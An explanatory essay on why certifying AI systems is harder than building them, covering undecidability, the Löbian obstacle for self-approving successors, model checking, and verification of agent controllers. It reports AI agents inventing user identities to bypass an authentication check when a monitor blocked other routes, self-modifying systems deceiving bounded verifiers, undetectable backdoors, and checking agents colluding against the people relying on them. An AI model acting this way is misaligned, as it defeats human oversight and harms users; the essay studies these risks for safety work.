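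Gumbau Mezquita infers that even if a system is known to be safe, no algorithm can tell in advance whether its next version will be. This does not follow. In one of the paper's own examples, a system is safe if it answers every input, and Φ makes the next version answer input 0 as before but run forever on all others. The next version is therefore never safe, so an algorithm can correctly predict that a system known to be safe will become unsafe. What no algorithm can decide in this example is whether an arbitrary system was safe to begin with.

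The inference does hold for some other operators. Suppose a system is safe if it answers 0 to input 0, and the next version is safe only if the current one eventually gives some answer to input 1. Predicting whether a safe system will stay safe then requires solving a halting problem.

Engineers could avoid such an operator by letting a system install a new version only if it comes with a proof that the new version is safe. If the proofs are sound, no safe system has an unsafe successor, so the theorem's conditions no longer hold. The system would miss safe improvements that lack a proof. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that limiting Φ to a fixed set of permitted changes can avoid the theorem, though the system loses some capacity for self-improvement, and that it is an empirical question whether a particular deployed system ever becomes unsafe without being detected.

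The paper also claims that a self-modifying system can deceive any "bounded" verifier forever. Like Agarwal's statistical barrier, this result assumes that the verifier checks only the system's behavior on finitely many inputs. The deceptive system gives good answers on those inputs and bad answers on all others, and a verifier that read the program could detect this.

Gumbau Mezquita's last argument is that using one AI system to supervise another does not help, because a supervisor that can judge everything a general AI system might do must also be a general AI system, and so is just as hard to certify. This is a problem if the supervisor has to work out the other system's behaviour itself, but much less of one if the other system or its designers must supply a proof, because checking a proof takes far less ability than finding one. Coq could not have found the proofs that the last 13 five-state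 machines run forever on its own, but it could check them once people had written them.

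## Why the limits weigh more on certifying a system than on building one

No program can correctly sort all AI systems into safe and unsafe ones, but the theorems behind this result do not limit how well any one system can play chess or write software. The argument for this asymmetry has three premises.

1. A capable system does well on the tasks it meets. It may make some errors and decline some tasks.
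2. A certificate covers every input in a stated range, and a single exception makes it false.
3. Undecidability rules out only procedures that answer every one of infinitely many cases correctly and in finite time.

Undecidability rules out a sound and complete verifier for arbitrary programs. Few other useful tasks require a correct answer about every possible program, so undecidability limits verification directly but seldom limits capability.

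Put this way, the argument overstates the gap, because it compares building one system with judging all of them. A developer wants to certify only their own system, and no theorem about arbitrary programs rules that out. For a single system, the case for an asymmetry is weaker and rests on the fact that a system can work well without anyone knowing why, while certifying it requires someone to find a proof.

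### Predictors that work without a proof

In some cases, good systems exist but cannot be proved good. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves this for programs that read the beginning of a sequence of bits and guess the next bit. Such a predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, it never guesses wrong. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor is n-strong if it learns every sequence of complexity n or less.

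Legg shows how to construct an n-strong predictor for any n. Let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that keep producing output forever. To predict bit k + 1, the predictor runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have each produced k + 1 bits. It then finds one of these whose first k bits match the sequence so far and predicts that program's next bit. Once k is large enough, only the h programs that produce output forever reach k + 1 bits, and any that generate a different sequence have already failed to match, so the predictor makes no more errors.

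The difficulty is that no program can compute h for every n. Since h lies between 0 and 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, a programmer could in principle write one version of the predictor for each possible value, and the version with the right value would be n-strong. For large n, however, nobody can prove of any version that it is the right one:

1. No program much shorter than n bits can be, or can output, an n-strong predictor, because the sequence that contradicts a predictor's every guess is hardly more complex than the predictor itself.
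2. Choose a consistent formal system that can express claims about predictors. Write a program that goes through all its proofs until it finds one showing that some particular predictor is n-strong, then outputs that predictor.
3. This search program is short. It contains the rules of the formal system, whose length is fixed, and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down.
4. If the search succeeded for a large n, a short program would have output an n-strong predictor, which step 1 rules out.
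5. The formal system therefore contains no such proof, although infinitely many n-strong predictors exist.

For reasonable choices of formal system, Legg estimates that this happens once n reaches about 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text. Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

Under the theorem, a predictor can work even though nobody can prove that it does, but this is little help to builders. Picking the right version out of 2¹⁰⁰¹ by luck is not a practical way to build one, and nothing in the proof suggests that experiments would find it. Legg also proves that very strong predictors are needed only for sequences that are extremely slow to compute. One short predictor learns every sequence for which some program reaches the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large n. That predictor is far too slow to use, but Legg proves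 that it works. In this case, therefore, the gap between what works and what anyone can prove works exists only for sequences that nobody could compute very far.

### Producing an answer and checking one

Everyday experience suggests the opposite, that checking is easier than producing. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve, although anyone can check a completed grid at once. Wei also notes that a team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a website like Instagram, while checking whether the site works is quick.

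Sudoku belongs to NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has evidence that a program can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that for some of these problems, finding the evidence takes far longer than checking it. But NP includes only problems whose evidence is easy to check, and outside NP, checking can be harder than building. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints 0 and stops, but no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

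The sudoku player has to solve a puzzle that somebody else set, whereas the programmer can write any program that halts. The judge of arbitrary programs also has a harder job than most customers, who can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt, or insist on a proof. Such evidence can make checking much easier. For example, multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 takes seconds, but nobody knows a fast general method for recognising that a large number is the product of exactly two primes. If the two primes are supplied with the number, checking is quick again.

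| Object | Producing one | Judging an arbitrary one | Judging one that comes with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution to a given sudoku | Slow if the puzzle is hard | Quick | No evidence needed |
| Product of exactly two primes | Quick | No fast method known | Quick, given the two primes |
| Program that halts | Quick | Undecidable | Possible, by following a record of its run |
| Program that never outputs a number above 100 | Quick | Undecidable | Possible, by checking a proof, if one exists |

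Checking a system is hard mostly because it involves showing that something never happens. Examples can support most claims about capability, whereas most claims about safety can be refuted by a single example. One input that triggers a flaw is usually enough to show that the flaw exists, but no test that simple shows that there are none. A few minutes of clicking can show that a website works for ordinary users, but it can't rule out that an attacker could read their private messages. Reviewers of scientific papers find reviewing easier than writing partly because nobody expects them to catch every mistake.

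### Choosing programs that have proofs

Verification can keep up with building if builders choose programs that are easy to prove things about. In the online discussion *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much from studying AI source*, one contributor mentions programming languages in which every program that passes the language's own checks halts. Coq, the proof system used for the five-state busy beavers, is one of them. A Coq function can call itself only on a smaller piece of its input, so the calls eventually end.

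A language in which every program halts has to leave out some programs that halt. One of these is its own interpreter, `run(p, x)`, which runs any program p in the language on input x. If the language contained `run`, it would also contain the program that takes x, computes `run(x, x)` and adds 1. Given its own text, that program would have to output a number one greater than its own output, which is impossible. Engineers can often accept such losses, for example by using an interpreter that stops after a set number of steps. Many websites make a similar choice when they let users format comments with a few simple symbols instead of HTML, because it is hard to check that arbitrary HTML is harmless.

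Training adjusts a neural network's parameters, often billions of them, to reduce its errors on examples. If two networks behave identically but only one has a short proof of good behaviour, ordinary training does not favour that one. The difficulty of verifying today's AI systems therefore comes more from how developers make them than from undecidability, and developers could reduce it by giving up some performance to get proofs.

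Developers can also train a system without a specification. Networks learned to recognise cats from labelled photographs, although nobody has defined exactly which arrangements of pixels show a cat. Verification needs such a definition, so this difference between building and verifying would remain even if every well-defined question about programs were decidable and quick to answer.

A builder may also want a system to be hard to check. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that the maker of certain kinds of model can hide behaviour in it that no computationally feasible examination will reveal. A sound verifier would abstain, and the customer could refuse the model. The danger is greater for a customer who has no proof and trusts the model because a search found no flaws.

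### Programs that read each other's code

Predicting what other programs will do is a useful ability, so a limit on verification might also limit capability. Thought experiments about AI often assume that one agent can read another's source code and work out, for example, whether the other would give in to blackmail. The discussion of Rice's theorem began with the question of whether the theorem makes this impossible. It does rule out an agent that can read every other agent correctly, but an agent only needs to read the particular opponents it meets.

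Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study agents of this kind in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Here the players are programs, and each receives the other's text before it chooses. One program, CliqueBot, cooperates only with exact copies of itself. A more flexible one searches for proofs:

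```
DupocBot(opponent):
    search for a proof, at most k characters long,
        that opponent cooperates with DupocBot
    if there is one then cooperate
    else defect
```

No opponent can exploit DupocBot, as long as the formal system it uses proves only truths. Andrew Critch and colleagues proved that two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough. One might expect both to defect, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, which looks circular.

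The explanation is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a formal system to which Gödel's second theorem applies, and let S be any statement. Löb's theorem is that if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S. It has a short derivation from Gödel's theorem:

1. Suppose that T proves "if T proves S, then S".
2. Let T* be T with the additional axiom "not S". T* then proves that T does not prove S.
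3. If T does not prove S, then adding "not S" to T leads to no contradiction. T can prove this fact, so T* proves that T* is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, T* is therefore inconsistent.
5. Since adding "not S" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves S.

Let S be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy, and suppose there is no limit on proof length. If T proves S, each copy finds a proof and cooperates, so S is true. T can prove this from the program's code, so T proves "if T proves S, then S". By Löb's theorem, T proves S, and the two copies cooperate. With a length limit, the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem that accounts for proof length.

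Incompleteness still limits DupocBot. It defects against any program that would have cooperated but whose cooperation has no proof of at most k characters. DupocBot misses some opportunities this way but can still play well, and a program willing to act on probable predictions could recover some of them. Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs with only partial information about each other. In their experiments, more information led to more cooperation. They see this as a warning, because developers sometimes use one AI agent to check another, and two agents that can predict each other well may cooperate against the people who rely on the check.

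### Approving a better version

Capability depends directly on verification when a system may improve itself only after something has approved the improvement. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, study an automated gate, such as a set of tests or a reviewing program, that must accept or reject every proposed update. They use a very simple measure of quality: a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and otherwise scores 0. Suppose the current program scores 0, and consider this candidate to replace it:

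```
candidate(0):
    if gate(current, candidate) = "accept" then output 0
    else output 1
```

The candidate is an improvement exactly when the gate rejects it, so no gate that always finishes can accept all improvements and nothing else. Random choices do not help, because if a gate gave the right verdict on every candidate with a probability of at least two thirds, a program could work through all its possible coin tosses, calculate how often it accepts, and so always find the right verdict, which is impossible.

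A sound gate rejects this candidate, but the loss is small, because a program that prints 1 scores just as high and is easy to approve. Moser and colleagues therefore ask whether a program could at least find one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one. They construct a list on which it can't, because the only possible improvement outputs 0 if the searching program selects it and 1 if it doesn't. A developer could avoid this by generating proposals that are easy to approve, so the result does not show that self-improvement must stop.

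Testing each of a limited number of proposals for a limited time makes the problem solvable, but the guarantee then covers only the test score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the test score while the true score falls.

### Why an agent cannot vouch for its equal

An agent that judges its own replacement faces a further problem, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013 and called the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T, but finds proofs faster. Building the successor is itself an action, so the agent must first prove that doing so is safe.

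1. The agent knows the successor's program. It can prove that if the successor takes an action b, then T proves "b is safe".
2. To conclude that everything the successor does will be safe, it also needs to prove that, for every b, if T proves "b is safe", then b is safe.
3. By Löb's theorem, T proves this about a particular action only if T already proves that the action is safe.
4. If T proved it about every action, T would prove every action safe, including disastrous ones.
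5. The agent therefore cannot approve the successor in this way, even though the successor's standards are exactly its own.

The agent could still approve a successor by proving in advance that each of the successor's actions is safe. But it would then need to foresee those actions and find the proofs itself, so it would gain little from having a better successor.

This last point is the reason for what researchers call Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, introduces a paper on it by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. They argue that an agent must reason about a smarter successor in general terms, since an agent that could predict the successor's actions in detail would already be as smart. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the chess computer Deep Blue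 as an example. People who knew how Deep Blue searched through possible moves could justifiably believe that it was trying to win and was reasoning effectively, without working out its exact moves.

In a formal proof, Vingean reflection means that the agent proves a claim about every action its successor takes without listing those actions. The agent gives up detailed predictions so that it can reason about a successor more capable than itself. Vingean reflection is a condition that a solution should meet, and does not by itself remove the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem.

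### Weaker systems and fixed checkers

The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ with added axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, and construct T₂ and T₃ in the same way. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, and so on down to T₀, where the chain ends. Alexander's ranked machines, each of which knows that the machines below it are truthful, have the same structure. Starting with a stronger system allows more generations, but each generation can still prove less than the one before, even though it is meant to be an improvement.

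Another possibility is to weaken the rules for reasoning about knowledge. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces Löb's theorem to three rules, combined with sentences that refer to themselves:

- If an agent knows A and knows that A implies B, it knows B.
- If it knows A, it knows that it knows A.
- It knows everything that the logic itself proves.

Most logics of knowledge also assume that whatever an agent knows is true, so they prove "if the agent knows S, then S" for every S. Löb's theorem then implies that they prove every S, including contradictions. A similar problem affects logics of belief that assume only that an agent's beliefs are consistent. The paper finds that several standard logics, which economists, philosophers and computer scientists use to model agents, fail in this way once they allow self-referential sentences. It proposes two replacements that do not.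 Any logic that avoids the failure has to give up some assumption, for instance that an agent who knows a fact also knows that it knows it.

Engineers can also keep the judgement about soundness outside the agent. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes systems that may modify themselves only if each change comes with a proof that a small, trusted checker accepts. A person, a language model or a search program can propose the change, and nobody has to trust the proposer.

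Amin's example is an interpreter that can change its own rules. One change gives meaning to expressions that previously had none, so that (2 3 4) multiplies the three numbers and yields 24. The system accepts this change because it comes with a Lean proof that existing calculations are unaffected (1 + 2 is still 3). Another change would double every numerical result. No proof that it preserves existing results can exist, so the system refuses it.

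Such a design can avoid the Löbian obstacle if each version needs only a proof that its own actions meet the specification and that it will submit any further change to the same checker. Engineers who trust the checker can then infer that every later version will meet the specification too, without the system having to prove this. However, the system cannot replace its checker with a stronger one on its own. In Amin's design, a system can change the conditions for accepting a modification only with approval from the level above, and the small program that checks the Lean proofs remains trusted throughout.

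### Evidence instead of proof

Löb's theorem prevents an agent from proving that all its proofs are correct, but not from being confident that they are. Mathematicians have long used ordinary arithmetic without finding a contradiction, and most are highly confident that there is none. An agent that accepts such evidence can build a successor that uses the same system T, because it no longer needs the proof that Löb's theorem rules out. Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They studied proof-based agents because these seemed to be the best available model of abstract reasoning about a successor.

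In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. This removes the obstacle posed by the theorem, but does not by itself show that an agent able to modify itself would keep its safety properties. Demski and colleagues sketch proofs that certain agents would have no incentive to modify themselves. These agents choose the action with the highest expected value, judged as if they were committing themselves before learning anything about their situation.

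Their simplest theorem covers an agent that chooses all its future actions at once. If outcomes depend only on what the agent does, and not on how it thinks, it gains nothing by modifying itself, because it could have chosen the same actions anyway. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, since an agent that has already fixed every later action does not have to trust anyone.

In a better version, the agent chooses its actions one at a time and knows only that its later choices will follow the same rule. The proof then needs the strong assumptions that each modification changes only one of the agent's responses and that the agent knows how valuable its best future action will be before knowing which action that is. Demski and colleagues compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith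 in Joint Argmax* relaxes this assumption by letting the agent misjudge these values at first, provided that its errors average out to zero as it learns. Because the average is taken over an endless future, this condition gives little protection against one early mistake that the agent can't undo.

A realistic agent would also be uncertain about mathematics, since it can't work out every consequence of what it knows. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a theory of such uncertainty. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and keeps revising them, so that no bookmaker using a reasonably simple and fast strategy can keep winning money from it. This is a weaker standard than that of an ideal reasoner, which would never accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. According to Demski and colleagues, a logical inductor's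 beliefs have good properties even when they are about the inductor itself.

Logical induction gives up certainty and any guarantee about the inductor's beliefs at a particular time. Its early beliefs can be almost arbitrary, and the known method is much too slow to use. Demski and colleagues add that logical induction does not support a satisfactory version of the decision rule they study, which is judged from the agent's earliest and least reliable beliefs. They have conjectures about how to fix this but have not proved them.

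The remaining argument for proof is that small risks add up. Suppose an agent approves each successor with 99.9% confidence, this confidence is accurate, and mistakes in different generations are independent. After 1,000 generations, the chance that every approval was correct is only about 37%. Later versions might notice and correct an earlier mistake, but an unsafe version might not try to. An agent that relies on evidence would therefore have to replace itself rarely, or reach much higher confidence before each replacement than people usually have in complicated software.

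## Model checking: exploring every state of a finite system

The halting problem is undecidable for machines with unlimited memory, but every real machine has a limit. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ configurations, where a configuration includes everything that determines the next step. If the machine receives no further input once it has started, a program can decide whether it halts:

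1. Run the machine one step at a time.
2. If it stops, answer "halts".
3. If it returns to an earlier configuration, answer "runs forever". The next step depends only on the configuration, so the machine will go round the same loop again and again.

One of these two outcomes must occur within 2ⁿ steps. The program can detect a loop without storing all the configurations by running a second copy of the machine at double speed. If there is a loop, the fast copy will eventually catch up with the slow one. The `contrary` construction does not refute this checker, because `contrary` would have to contain it. The checker needs more memory than the machine it examines, so `contrary` would not fit into n bits.

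Exploring every state can take impractically long. A memory of 300 bits, enough for about 38 characters of text, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ configurations. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need more than 10⁶⁴ years to simulate a machine that counts through them all. The question is decidable but intractable, and intractability, unlike undecidability, leaves room for faster methods.

### States, transitions and properties

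Model checking is a family of such methods. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Joseph Sifakis and Jean-Pierre Queille in France, invented it independently in the early 1980s. *Model Checking*, the 2009 Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, describes how it works.

An engineer first describes the system as a finite set of states and says which basic facts are true in each. Transitions specify which states can follow which. A state may have several successors, because the system may receive different inputs or because several processes may take their steps in any order. The engineer then writes the required property in temporal logic, which adds to ordinary logic a few symbols for what happens over time:

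| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AG p | p is true in every state the system can reach |
| AF p | Whatever happens, p becomes true sooner or later |
| EF p | The system can reach a state in which p is true |

The symbols combine. AG EF start, for example, means that the system can always get back to its starting state.

To check AG p, the program follows every transition from the starting state, then every transition from the states it finds, until it finds no new states. To check AF p, the program works backwards. It collects the states where p is true, adds every state whose successors are all in the collection, and repeats this until the collection stops growing. AF p holds if the starting state is in the collection.

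If the property fails, most model checkers return a counterexample, a run of the system that violates the property. Clarke notes that counterexamples are so useful for finding bugs that some people use model checking only to get them.

### Two processes and one printer

Suppose two processes share a printer and must never print at the same time. Each has a flag that the other can see, and each runs this program:

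```
repeat forever:
    W: wait until the other process's flag is down
    R: raise own flag
    C: print, then lower own flag
```

A state is a pair of letters showing which line each process will carry out next. In RW, for instance, process 1 is about to raise its flag and process 2 is still waiting. A process's flag is up only while it is at C. The property is AG ¬(C₁ ∧ C₂), meaning that the processes are never both at C. Starting from WW, the search goes as follows:

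| Steps from the start | New states |
|---|---|
| 0 | WW |
| 1 | RW, WR |
| 2 | CW, RR, WC |
| 3 | CR, RC |
| 4 | CC |

CC violates the property, and the counterexample is WW → RW → RR → CR → CC. Each process reads the other's flag as down before either has raised its own, and then both print. A tester could run this program thousands of times without hitting this timing.

One repair is to merge W and R into a single indivisible step, so that nothing can happen between looking at the other flag and raising one's own. The search now finds only three states: WW, CW and WC. None of them violates the property and no others remain to explore, so this proves that the property holds.

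The repaired program still fails a second property, AG(W₁ → AF C₁), which requires that whenever process 1 is waiting, it eventually prints. The counterexample is the loop WW → WC → WW, in which process 2 prints repeatedly and process 1 never prints. Suppose the processes instead use a sign that shows whose turn it is, and each process changes the sign to the other's number after printing. The system then has four states, which follow one another in a ring, and both properties hold.

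That last result depends on the model's assumption that each process always tries to print again. If process 2 could stop trying to print while the sign showed its number, process 1 would wait forever. A model checker would find this failure only if the engineer had included that possibility in the model.

### Containing the growth in states

The time needed to check a formula of this kind is proportional to the size of the state graph, but the graph can be very large. Ten processes with three states each have up to 59,049 combined states, and a hundred have up to about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Clarke and colleagues call this state explosion the major problem in model checking. It is unavoidable in the worst case unless every problem solvable with polynomial memory is also solvable in polynomial time, which few computer scientists believe. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that work on the systems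 engineers actually build.

**Symbolic representation.** A formula can describe a huge set of states without listing them. In a 300-bit machine, "the first bit is 1" describes about 10⁹⁰ states. In *Symbolic Model Checking* (1992), Burch, Clarke and colleagues stored sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which are flow charts that test one bit at a time in a fixed order and share identical parts. The program computes the successors of a whole set at once. Each set has only one diagram for a given bit order, so it is easy to check whether the set has stopped growing.

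Earlier methods, which listed states individually, had handled at most 10⁸ reachable states. Burch and colleagues verified models with more than 10²⁰. Their largest example, a simple processor circuit with 12-bit registers, had about 1.5 × 10²⁹ states, and later refinements handled more than 10¹²⁰. The diagram for the circuit's transitions grew only in proportion to the number of bits in a register, because little information passed from one bit position to the next. The method gives the same guarantee as a search of every state, but the diagram is not always small. For a circuit that multiplies two numbers, it grows exponentially whatever the order of the bits.

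**Partial-order reduction** lets a model checker avoid exploring every order of independent steps. If ten processes each take one private step, there are 3,628,800 possible orders, which together pass through 1,024 states and all end in the same one. A model checker can follow a single order and visit 11 states. The result is the same as long as the property being checked does not depend on the order of these steps. The method does not help with circuits whose parts all update together on each clock tick, because there are no alternative orders to skip.

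**Bounded model checking.** Another approach is to ask only whether something goes wrong within k steps. A program writes this question as one long formula:

```
start(s0) and step(s0, s1) and ... and step(s(k-1), sk)
    and (bad(s0) or ... or bad(sk))
```

It passes the formula to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values of the variables that make the formula true. Any solution is a counterexample. For the faulty printer program, the formula has no solution for k = 3 but has one for k = 4. Deciding whether such a formula has a solution is NP-complete, yet modern solvers often handle very large formulas. Clarke and colleagues report a circuit with 9,510 memory elements for which the formula had about 4 million variables. The solver found the shortest counterexample, 37 steps long, in 69 seconds.

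Bounded model checking searches the first k steps of a system's execution. Every counterexample it finds is real, but finding none shows only that nothing goes wrong within those k steps. To prove that nothing ever goes wrong, it must use a k at least as large as the number of steps needed to reach the most distant state, which is usually hard to calculate.

**Abstraction refined by counterexamples.** The program can also merge many states into one and check the smaller system. The merged system allows everything the original does, and usually more, so a proof that it is safe also holds for the original. A counterexample may be false, however, because it may use a transition that the merging introduced. The program therefore tests each counterexample on the original system. If the counterexample is false, the program splits some of the merged states to rule it out and checks again. This process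 must end because the system has finitely many states, but it may have to undo most of the merging first.

### Programs with unbounded data

Abstraction also makes it possible to check programs that have no fixed limit on their memory. Ball, Levin and Rajamani (2011), in *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, describe a Microsoft tool for checking device drivers, the programs through which Windows controls hardware. Drivers have to follow rules when they call Windows. One rule is that a driver must acquire and release a lock alternately, as this fragment does:

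```
if x > 0 then acquire lock
copy data
if x > 0 then release lock
```

SLAM replaces the driver with a "Boolean program", which has the same branches, loops and procedure calls but only true-or-false variables.

1. At first the only variable is "the lock is held". Nothing records x, so at each `if` the Boolean program may go either way.
2. The search finds a run that skips the first line and carries out the third, releasing a lock that the driver never acquired.
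3. SLAM looks for an input that would make the real driver take this path. There is none, because x would have to be both above 0 and not above 0.
4. SLAM adds the variable "x > 0" and searches again. This time it finds no violation, so the real driver obeys the rule.

A Boolean program may have infinitely many states, because its procedures can call one another to any depth. Checking it is still decidable, so step 2 always finishes. But repeating steps 2 to 4 may go on forever, with SLAM ruling out one false counterexample after another and never finding a proof or a real bug. This is to be expected, because the problem SLAM tries to solve is undecidable.

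In practice it rarely does. Microsoft packaged SLAM with a set of rules as Static Driver Verifier, and the version released with Windows 7 had these results for two kinds of driver:

| | Windows Driver Model | Windows Driver Framework (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that gave no result | 3.5% | 0.04% |
| Reported defects that were real | 90% | 98% |

Microsoft applied the tool after all its other checks, and it still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers. A separate run checked 100 drivers against 80 rules in about 30 hours on an eight-core machine. It stopped any check that took more than 20 minutes, and over 97% of the checks gave a useful answer.

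Drivers suit the method because they are fairly small (the largest in that run had about 30,000 lines) and most of the rules concern the order of calls, not complicated data. Ball and colleagues say that SLAM cannot handle programs with hundreds of thousands of lines, or prove properties that depend on the structure of linked data in memory. Its results also depend on simplified, handwritten models of the Windows functions that drivers call. Rules were hard to write at first (a senior manager remarked that it took a Ph.D.), but summer interns later wrote rules that found real bugs. Microsoft wrote the rules for the newer framework while designing it, and tried to redesign any part whose rule was awkward to express.

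### Proving that programs stop

The same machinery can prove termination. Take this loop, where the user chooses a branch in each round:

```
while x > 0 and y > 0:
    either x := x - 1 and y := y + 1
    or     y := y - 1
```

In 1949 Turing proposed the classic method, which is to find a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall forever. Here 2x + y works. It drops by 1 in either branch and is positive whenever a round begins, so the loop must end.

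Now let the first branch set y to any whole number the user types. No whole-number quantity of this kind works any more, since y may jump by any amount. But between any two rounds, however far apart, x has fallen if the user took the first branch at least once, and otherwise y has fallen. This proves that the loop ends. If it ran forever, we could label every pair of rounds "x fell" or "y fell", and by Ramsey's theorem there would be an infinite series of rounds in which all pairs have the same label. One of the two numbers would then fall infinitely often while staying above 0, which is impossible.

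Considering rounds that are far apart is essential. If the second branch also let the user reset x, each round would still lower x or y, but two rounds together might lower neither, and the loop could run forever.

A tool can turn this argument into a check that a program like SLAM can run. It adds code that records x and y in some arbitrary round and signals an error if neither is lower in a later round. If the checker proves that the error never occurs, the loop terminates. If it finds a counterexample, the tool looks for another quantity that falls along that path, adds it to the list and tries again. In *Termination Proofs for Systems Code*, Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko present Terminator, a tool of this kind that could handle program fragments of more than 20,000 lines, with nested loops and pointers. They tested it on device drivers. Such tools can also prove that every call to acquire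 a lock is eventually followed by one to release it.

Termination provers sometimes return "unknown", especially for programs that multiply variables or use complicated data structures. They can also fail on short programs. The loop in the Collatz problem takes only a few lines, but no tool has determined whether it stops for every starting number.

### Checking designs at Amazon

Companies often check a design before writing the code. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, have done so since 2011, according to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015). They began with TLA+, a specification language close to ordinary mathematics. Brooker and Desai, in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (2025), report that many engineers found TLA+ hard to learn, so AWS also adopted P, in which a design is a set of state machines that send each other messages.

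AWS used P when it changed its storage service, S3, so that anyone reading a file always gets the latest version. Model checking found several design errors early. Engineers can also use it to make a system faster, by checking whether a risky shortcut breaks anything. While modelling Amazon's Aurora database, a team found a way to cut committing a transaction from two network round trips to one and a half without losing any safety property.

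A correct design does not guarantee correct code. Since 2023 AWS has had a tool, PObserve, that compares logs from running systems with the P model. This can reveal a mismatch, but only in runs that have taken place. For a few critical components, such as key parts of its Nitro Isolation Engine, AWS also proves properties of the code itself (Parno 2026, *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus*).

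### AI agents and their controllers

An AI agent usually consists of a language model and a conventional program, the controller, that carries out the actions the model chooses. Many controllers follow an explicit graph, with nodes for calling the model, using a tool or asking a person for approval. These graphs are small enough to search completely.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts such graphs automatically from four widely used frameworks. The tool converts a rule such as "a person must approve before the agent deletes anything" into a small state machine, then explores every combination of a graph node and a state of the rule. It assumes the language model can choose any available branch, so the result holds whatever the model does, and nobody has to verify the neural network. If the rule can fail, the tool returns a path that breaks it.

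Checking took less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. Of 18 workflows that the researchers wrote as a test set, 27% had structural defects such as dead ends, and 55% broke a rule requiring human approval. These figures are not estimates for real products. The guarantee covers only the route through the graph, not what the model writes or whether the person should have approved it. It no longer holds if the agent changes its own graph while running.

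Other agents make up their plans as they go. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found none that demonstrated model checking on realistic long tasks, where a plan may involve hundreds of actions. They consider specification the main bottleneck. In one benchmark, GPT-4o translated planning problems from English into a formal language. Its translations were grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. Newer models may do better, but if a translation is wrong, the checker's answer will be correct for the mistranslated problem and may be wrong for the original.

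A company can instead check each action just before the agent takes it. In December 2026 AWS launched Greenlight, which uses automated reasoning to block tool calls that break a company's rules (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). AWS head Matt Garman argued for it by pointing out that small error rates add up over many steps (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*). An earlier AWS service checks tool calls against rules in Cedar, a language designed for automated analysis. AWS explains that this approach can scale only if the rules are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour.

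Blocking individual actions may not be enough to make an agent useful. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment with customer-service tasks in which a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one unsafe route, the agents found others, such as inventing user identities to get past an authentication check. Another system, Agent-C, enforces rules about sequences of actions by steering the model towards a permitted tool call as the model writes it. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Each result comes from a single study in a narrow setting, so it is too early to say how far either will generalise.

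## Abstract interpretation: proving properties by safe approximation

SLAM can check drivers with unbounded data because it replaces their variables with a few true-or-false facts. Patrick and Radhia Cousot had already set out a general theory of such replacements in *Abstract interpretation* (1977). In their method, a program is run on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. A description such as "x is between 0 and 4" must cover every value that x can have at that point in the program, but it may also cover values that x never has there. If all the covered values meet the specification, then every real run does too, and the verdict "safe" is always right. If a covered value violates the specification, the analysis gives a warning, which is a false alarm if no real run produces such a value.

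### Domains, abstraction and concretisation

An abstract domain is the collection of descriptions that an analyser can use, ordered by how precise they are. Two functions connect the descriptions with sets of actual values:

- **Abstraction** (α) takes a set of values to the most precise description that covers it. If the descriptions are intervals of whole numbers, α({0, 2, 4}) = [0, 4].
- **Concretisation** (γ) takes a description to the set of all values it covers, so γ([0, 4]) = {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}.

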